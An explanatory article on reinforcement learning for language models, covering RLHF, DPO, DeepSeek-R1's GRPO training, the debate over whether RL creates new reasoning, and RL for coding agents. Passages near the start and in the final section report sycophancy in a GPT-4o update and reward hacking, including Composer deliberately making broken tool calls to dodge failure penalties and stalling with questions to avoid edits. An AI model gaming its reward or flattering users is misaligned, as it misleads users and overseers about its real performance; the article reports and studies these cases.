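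Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than guessing. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. The limit grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They confirmed the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula implies that K should increase with the logarithm of M, since a smaller K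 wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the book, Lambert describes a case in a released product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise almost anything users said. When one user claimed to be a god and a prophet, the model called it "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company's internal measurements had looked good during training, much as the small reward models' scores had in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

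### Whether this is reinforcement learning in the full sense

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in August 2024 that RLHF hardly counts as reinforcement learning. In remarks that Willison quotes, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" and pointed out that training can't go on for long before the language model learns to exploit it. The Decoder reports his argument that if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo this way, people would have compared pairs of board positions, and the program would have learned to reach positions that looked good to them, whether or not those positions led to a win. Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model in an open domain. Models trained on answers that a program can check soon made that remark out of date for mathematics and code, but his criticism of learned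 rewards still applies.

Other objections concern the structure of the problem. Ouyang and colleagues themselves describe their setting as a bandit problem, in which the agent makes one choice, receives one reward and starts afresh, so the model's answer has no effect on the next prompt. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, extend the argument to later training in which answers are checked for correctness. Because the state is just the list of tokens chosen so far, they argue, writing an answer amounts to making a single choice among all possible answers. The algorithm they examine, a relative of PPO without a critic, also gives every token in an answer equal credit. They show that under these assumptions it reduces to a form of supervised learning in which the model imitates its own correct answers and avoids its incorrect ones. In their experiments, this simpler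 procedure did about as well.

RLHF fits the definition of reinforcement learning, because the model tries actions and a reward determines which become more likely. But as InstructGPT used it, it is a very simple case, because the model doesn't have to act in a world that responds. A Go player sees the opponent's reply before choosing the next move, while a model writing an answer receives no new information between tokens. This difference matters more than the single reward at the end, since AlphaZero also received only one per game. Even given Samineni and colleagues' result, the model still benefits from learning from its own attempts, as Ross's kart driver did.

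Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives up even that. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the problem of maximizing reward with a drift penalty:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0. With a β of 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and with a β of 0.1 it does so almost always. For real prompts nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving for the reward:

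r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then replace the reward model. DPO adjusts them directly to fit the raters' choices, as in ordinary supervised learning, and the model generates no new answers during training. On summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or outperformed PPO.

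If DPO can reach the same objective without the trial-and-error loop, then the loop is a convenience and not the source of RLHF's effect. Over-optimization still occurs without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that answer quality from DPO and similar methods follows the same curve that Gao and colleagues found, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. In the RLHF Book, Lambert says that reinforcement learning still tends to produce better models than the simpler methods, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify or explain.

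### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Tülu 3, a model whose developers published their whole procedure in 2024, was trained first on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The largest companies have not released comparable details, but according to the RLHF Book, their models go through many rounds of such training. Preference training mainly affects tone, format and other qualities that are hard to specify, and it affects ability less. Understanding AI likewise describes the current role of this training as making models pleasant, suitably brief and unlikely to give offense.

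Human raters also supply less of the feedback. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model rates answers against a written list of principles and its ratings are used as the reward. People write the principles but don't have to compare the answers, which makes feedback much cheaper. The model that rates the answers is still a learned approximation, though, and training can exploit its errors.

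In 2016 Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake in which prediction was the bulk, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. InstructGPT's computing budget fits that description well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* suggests that reinforcement learning may now be a larger part of training agents than LeCun's comparison implies.

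## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning from answers that can be checked

Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable reward than InstructGPT's learned model of human preferences. A short program can compare the language model's final answer with the known one, or run its code on test cases, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Tülu 3 paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training can continue for thousands of steps because the check is much harder to exploit than a reward model. The best-documented result is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with freely downloadable weights.

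### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of thought, in which it can break a problem into parts, correct a mistake or try another approach. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was already a common way to get better answers. OpenAI's new step was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought itself.

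OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares GPT-4o and o1 on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used to answer each problem. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the raw chains of thought, so outsiders could not tell how the method worked until DeepSeek described its own.

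### R1-Zero: no worked examples

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained transformer with 671 billion weights, and skipped the supervised stage in which InstructGPT had learned to imitate people's answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, the version published in *Nature*) explains that the team expected human examples of reasoning to limit what the model would try.

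DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the most common of several answers was used. The January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, but the same 86.7% with voting. Training did not change the network's architecture, in the narrow sense, so the whole gain came from changes to the weights.

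The gain did not extend to every kind of reasoning. In ARC Prize's tests, R1-Zero scored 14% and the finished R1 scored 15% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles.

### Group relative policy optimization

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a critic. The critic is usually about as large as the language model, and its task is hard, since a chain of thought can look hopeless a few lines before it succeeds. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024, does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares them with each other:

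A(i) = ( r(i) − mean ) / std

Here r(i) is the reward of answer i, and "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The group's mean replaces the critic as the baseline. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens of the two correct answers more probable and those of the six wrong ones less probable, within PPO's clipping limits.

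If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Such a question takes as much computing as any other but does not change the policy, apart from the penalty for drifting from a reference model. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore discards these groups and samples more questions until the batch contains only groups with both correct and wrong answers. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this step among DAPO's main changes.

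Groups with no correct answer are a new form of the exploration problem. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, about 15% of groups contain a correct answer. At 0.01%, only about one group in 600 does. A rare success has a large effect because the formula gives a single correct answer among 16 an advantage of 3.87. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *G3PO* that this advantage keeps growing with group size.

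### Why the answers grew longer

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions and 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its answers became much longer during training, although no reward depended on length. It began to check its results and compare approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and present it as evidence that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop such strategies by itself.

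Other causes probably contributed. A later revision of the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint reports that accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Pronesti and colleagues also describe a bias in the usual form of GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer.

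The checking behavior was not necessarily new, either. According to the revised preprint, some of the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not include these answers on purpose, but because of them R1-Zero may have started with some indirect exposure to how stronger models reason.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and its reasoning was often difficult to read. To build R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning.

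It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. A round of reinforcement learning followed, much like R1-Zero's but with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then had the model produce many answers, kept the best, and combined them with material on writing and other general tasks for a second round of fine-tuning. That set had about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated. A last round of reinforcement learning used both checkable answers and a learned model of human preferences. Guo and colleagues report these scores:

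| Test | R1-Zero | After first examples | After first RL | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond science questions (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval instruction following (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 answer preference (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

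The extra stages made R1 far better at following instructions and at writing answers that a judge preferred, but added only two points on AIME. On science questions R1 did worse than R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had therefore already produced almost all of R1's mathematical performance, though these results don't show whether it had also produced the underlying ability.

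### Success within many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already has the ability in some sense, and training may only make it succeed more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

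Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

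Distillation, in which a small model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did increase the number of problems the small model could solve. DeepSeek had seen a similar difference when it trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on R1's answers. The model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above its score after direct reinforcement learning.

A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing cannot explain their programming results either, because random code almost never passes a full set of tests.

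Xumeng Wen and colleagues nevertheless argue, in an ICLR 2026 paper, that guessing distorts the comparison. They count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Pronesti and colleagues summarize the result as a real gain from RLVR that ordinary pass@k hides. This method addresses the problem of guessing, but it relies on a language model to judge the reasoning, and that model can be wrong.

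Even with perfect measurement, we would still have to define what counts as a base model already having a skill. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts any base model would solve any problem. AlphaZero's random starting network could in principle have played a perfect game of chess by chance, but nobody concludes that it already had the skill. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number.

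Making known steps more reliable can also produce results that look new, because the model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes all of them about once in 90 attempts. At 98% per step, it does so about two times out of three. With 100 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about once in five billion attempts to about once in eight.

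### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, tested whether earlier reinforcement learning runs had been too short. It trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Even when both models were given many attempts at each problem, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model. The gains were mostly on tasks where the starting model had been weak. The starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can add to a reasoning model, not to a plain pretrained one.

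In a narrower test, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts, and found that a noticeable share became solvable during training. The base model may have been unlucky on some of these, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. But in a second experiment, training only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, whereas training on easier problems could lower it.

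This may explain why total coverage can fall even while a model learns something new. Training on problems a model can already solve concentrates probability on the solution it already produces most often, and the model loses alternatives that other problems require. On the hardest problems, every answer in a group is wrong. As a remedy, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

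### Random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another of Alibaba's models, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

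A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it cannot have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often worked through problems by writing code, which helped it reach correct answers, and training made it do this more often. Another group found signs that Qwen2.5 models had memorized parts of the same test during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

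A less extreme experiment supports the view that these models have a lot of unused ability. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the answers that would change its weights least if it trained on them, without checking whether they were correct. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics accuracy from 42.6% to 69.8%, slightly above the 67.1% reached by rewarding correct answers. The two methods tied on a smaller model.

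These experiments show that a higher test score is weak evidence of new reasoning, at least for Qwen2.5. They do not show that correct rewards never teach anything, and a result from one model family may not hold for others.

### The replications of 2026

The newest studies find both effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, they found the same result as Yue and colleagues: training improved scores on one attempt but lowered them on 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, training raised Qwen3's score from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of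 the change on a programming test.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies Qwen3 used in 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster. A strategy missing from 16 answers might still appear among 1,000, so these results are evidence that training greatly changed how often the model uses each strategy, but they don't prove that it produced new ones.

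Other comparisons vary with the model and the algorithm:

- In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, measured 128 attempts on five mathematics tests. DAPO raised the average for all three models they tried, by about 5 to 7 points, while GRPO raised it for two and lowered it for one. The tests cut answers off at the length allowed in training, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish in time.
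- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model solved only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Most of the benefit of short training was better formatting, though longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.
- *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models, but mainly makes success more frequent in a model with 32 billion weights.

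*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the networks' internals and reports that training changed the models' answers but left their internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. A model also may not keep using a learned strategy outside the training problems. In controlled tasks, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found models that used the intended method on familiar problems but fell back on a brittle one when the problems became harder.

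The evidence suggests that most of the gain from short training runs on mathematics comes from ability the model already had. It also shows that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, when the problems are hard enough and the model succeeds only occasionally. Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and modest amounts of training. They are weaker evidence about the largest companies' models, which train for much longer on many more kinds of tasks.

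### Returns to more computing

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, fits the gains from RLVR with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the amount of computing spent, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose training starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 hours on one processor. After 1,000 hours, the success rate is 40%. Ten times as much computing raises it to about 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only 3 points.

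Researchers can use the curve to estimate from a short run whether a longer one is worth paying for. They can also use it to distinguish changes to the method that raise the ceiling from those that only reach the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 held-out problems similar to those in training, so the ceiling applies to that kind of problem and is not a limit on the model's intelligence.

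OpenAI's charts for o1 look more like a straight line, with each tenfold increase in computing adding a similar number of points. This is compatible with an S-curve, whose middle is nearly straight on such a chart. Cheng and colleagues tested both forms on their own runs and found that how well each predicted later results depended on the training data and the type of test.

Few public figures show what share of computing goes to this stage. DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero and R1 took about 147,000 processor-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had used for DeepSeek-V3. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model was at "pretraining scale". The leading companies do not usually publish this breakdown for their current models, so the share in 2026 is uncertain.

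### Tasks that no program can mark

No program can check whether an essay is good or medical advice is sensible. The last stage of R1's training used a learned preference model to score such answers, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 began to exploit the preference model when trained on it for longer.

One alternative is a rubric, a list of specific requirements for a good answer, such as mentioning a drug's main side effect. A language model marks each requirement separately, which is easier than judging overall quality. Another is to combine a correctness check with a learned model's judgment. Pronesti and colleagues rank all correct answers above all incorrect ones and use the learned model only to order the answers within each group. On four sets of medical questions, this raised average accuracy to 65.2%, from 62.7% with GRPO and a correctness check alone, and the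 benefit carried over to open-ended questions marked with rubrics.

A general-purpose language model can also act as the checker. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer tasks. When the model gave each attempt a single grade, 27% of comparisons were ties. Averaging all the grades it might have given, weighted by their probabilities, removed many of the ties. With three separate criteria, the checker preferred the successful attempt to the failed one 78.3% of the time. That is useful for choosing among finished attempts, but a model trained against this checker could learn to exploit its many errors. Using the method as an additional reward in GRPO on mathematics problems made learning only about 1.1 times as efficient.

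*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to tell human answers from the model's, and rewards the model for answers that pass the check and also look human. In fixing faulty programs, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with small edits like a programmer's, while ordinary RLVR tended to rewrite whole functions. In story writing, where a language model served as the check, the share of stories judged better than a human's rose from 2% to 22%. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, the method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while models trained with ordinary RLVR learned to exploit the flaw instead of solving the puzzle.

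## Coding and computer-use agents: reinforcement learning over long tasks

In training, DeepSeek-R1 received one reward for each long answer it wrote. A coding agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times before anything checks its work. Companies train such agents with much the same methods, including GRPO and rewards from automatic checks, but every attempt requires a working computer for the agent to use.

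### The agent loop

The harness gives a language model a task and a list of tools. The model writes its reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of another call.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, describes its version in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The agent can read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Its policy is:

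π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the task, each a is an action, and each y is the tools' response. These responses come from outside the model, so the objection that RLHF involves only a single choice doesn't apply.

One task in Cursor's own test, CursorBench, starts with a short complaint from a programmer. The second and third attempts at a job had succeeded, yet the program still announced that all three had failed. An agent could repair the fault like this:

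| Step | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file that runs the job | A retry loop that looks correct | 0 |
| 2 | Search the logs | Two successes, then an old error, among unrelated warnings | 0 |
| 3 | Read the code that the build tool produces from the file | The translated code carries the first attempt's error over to later attempts | 0 |
| 4 | Write and run a test in which only the first attempt fails | The test fails with the error the programmer saw | 0 |
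| 5 | Rewrite the line that the build tool mistranslates | The file has changed | 0 |
| 6 | Run all the tests | They pass | 0 |
| 7 | Describe the repair and stop | None | 1 |

The state is the condition of the whole computer, including its files, logs and running programs. The problem is partially observable because the agent sees only what it asks to see. The passing tests in step 6 are an observation, not the reward, since the agent wrote one of them itself. The reward comes from a separate check after the agent stops. For Composer 2, the reward depends on whether the code is correct, whether it is short and whether it follows good programming practice.

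A computer-use agent runs in the same loop, but its observations are mostly screenshots and its actions are clicks and keystrokes.

### Building the training environments

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on one of DeepSeek's open models, divides a training task into a problem, an environment and a system that verifies the solution. People used to build most of these by hand, but DeepSeek now has agents build them, starting from public code repositories and from recorded sessions in which its models did badly.

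One agent checks that the software runs and can be tested automatically, then chooses a starting point and designs a change. It lists tests that should fail before the change and pass afterward, and tests that should pass both times, to catch solutions that break something else. Another agent installs the software in an isolated container and deletes anything that would reveal the answer. Several agents then attempt the task while an inspector looks for errors and a repair agent fixes them. For office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of business programs that accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output as the real ones.

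Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes creating some training tasks by having an agent remove a feature from a working program. Another agent must then rebuild the feature, and the program's original tests determine its reward.

Tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran an earlier version of the model 16 times on each task and discarded the tasks that version always solved. The Chinese company Zhipu built more than 10,000 environments from real software problems for *GLM-5* (2026).

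DeepSeek introduced no new algorithm for this stage of V4.1-Flash. It attributes essentially all of the stage's gains to larger and more varied sets of tasks with results that are easier to check. That explanation does not cover the model's whole improvement over its predecessor, because DeepSeek also changed the network and the pretraining data.

### Thousands of rollouts at once

Each update to the weights requires a large batch of complete attempts, called rollouts. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a batch consists of 16 tasks with 64 rollouts each, or 1,024 in all.

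Every rollout needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer that the agent can change or break without affecting other rollouts. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system that supplies these sandboxes. One unit of about 160 machines starts some 3 million sandboxes a day and runs up to 380,000 at once, almost 13 for each processor core. This is possible because a sandbox is mostly idle while the language model writes its next action.

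Rollouts take up most of the time. *PEARL* (2026) measured them at 81.8% of the total in an experiment with an 8-billion-weight model on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, even though the experiment assigned four times as many graphics processors to rollouts as to training. They also vary greatly in length. If most rollouts in a batch take ten minutes and one takes an hour, the processors spend most of that hour waiting.

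Asynchronous training avoids waiting for every rollout to finish. Once enough rollouts have finished, DeepSeek pauses the others, updates the weights, and resumes the paused rollouts under the new weights. *MOLT* (2026), which presents an open training framework, reports that asynchronous training ran 2.40 times as fast as training that waited for every rollout.

The drawback is that some of the data come from an outdated policy, as also happens when PPO makes several updates from one batch. DeepSeek limits the share of outdated samples and ignores tokens from versions that are too old. GLM-5's training limits the effect of tokens whose probability has moved too far in either direction. Cursor sends new weights to agents in the middle of a rollout, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent policy.

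Short rollouts also finish first, so the earliest batches contain too many of them and the model could learn to stop early. DeepSeek discards some of the short rollouts until the mix of lengths settles.

### Dividing credit over hundreds of steps

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly this credit matches what each step contributed in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Early in training, about 22% of the steps in failed rollouts had brought the agent closer to its goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful rollouts had not. Training with equal credit can still work, but it takes many rollouts.

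Cheng, He and colleagues instead merge the rollouts for a task into a single map. Wherever two rollouts reached an identical state, the map joins them, and the shortest known route from each state to the goal gives its distance d. The reward for a step that leads to state s′ is:

R = r ω^(d(s′) + c)

Here r is the reward for finishing the task, c is the cost of the step, and ω (omega) is a number between 0 and 1. With r = 1, c = 1 and ω = 0.9, a step to a state one move from the goal gets a reward of 0.9², or 0.81. A step from the same starting point to a state four moves from it gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Training then favors the first step even if its rollout failed. The method needs identical states to recur, as they do in a simulated kitchen, but two agents editing a large program will seldom leave it in exactly the same state.

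Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a method that doesn't depend on repeated states. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the probabilities of what the model would write after reading it. It then trains the model to match those probabilities more closely without the hint. The model is learning to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the hint, and Cursor uses this training alongside the ordinary reward.

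Long tasks can also exceed the model's context, in which case Composer 2 summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training discourages summaries that leave out something important. In Cursor's experiments, this method led to fewer errors than using a separate prompt to condense the text. The harness often controls what an agent remembers, but Composer 2 learned part of this through reinforcement learning.

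### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It continued the pretraining on a large body of code, added a short supervised stage, and then applied reinforcement learning. The combined effect is large on CursorBench, but the public tests show that other factors can change a score by nearly as much:

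| What changed | Test | Score before or lowest (%) | Score after or highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2, in Cursor's harness | CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Same | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| Same | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Harness only, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSWE | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| Reasoning effort only, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSWE | 66.0 | 74.2 |

DeepSeek ran identical weights in eight harness configurations, and the best scored 8.7 points above the worst. Raising the reasoning-length setting from 25 to 100 made almost as much difference. The choice of harness also complicates Cursor's comparison of Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own setup, which would reduce Composer 2's lead from 8.6 points to 0.7. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, so the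 25-point gain on CursorBench measures what specialized training added to a finished model.

In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of pretraining, Cursor gave a 30-billion-weight model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by the same supervised stage and an identical reinforcement learning run. The better a version predicted code before reinforcement learning, the more reward it earned by the end. Pretraining therefore affects how much reinforcement learning can achieve.

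Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models succeed more often on one attempt at mathematics problems but solve fewer of them over many attempts. Agents don't seem to show this decline. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared small models before and after training, and the trained ones stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. This held for GRPO, PPO and a method that assigns credit step by step, on tasks ranging from a grid game to multi-turn programming. Cursor also saw Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts rise together. The difference may arise because small gains in reliability at each step make a large difference over a long task.

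Some of the ability also carries over from simpler training. After Nvidia trained its model to write code repairs within a fixed procedure, the model also did better as an agent that chose its own steps.

None of these comparisons covers the strongest agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish test scores, prices and safety evaluations, and say in general terms that they use reinforcement learning, but they do not publish their training tasks, reward rules, network sizes or scores after each stage of training. Any figure for the share of reinforcement learning in the leading agents is therefore extrapolated from open models. Cursor could not compare its computing requirements with those of these companies, so it compared prices instead. Cursor itself was less open at first and, as Willison noted, would not name the original Composer's base model in October 2025.

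### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The chess program that captures pieces but loses the game is a simple example. Agents that can use a whole computer have many more opportunities to do this, because they may have access to the tests, the logs and the software that records the score.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on both artificial tasks and the reactions of real users, such as whether they keep its edits. Cursor can release an updated version every five hours. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make them deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

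Suppose success counts as +1, failure as −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because the example is discarded, so the broken call is the better choice. Cursor responded by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. A broken call would then be worth −1, which is worse than an honest attempt.

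During the same training, Composer also began asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because its reward depended partly on the edits it made. Such questions are often appropriate, so Cursor could not simply penalize them. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

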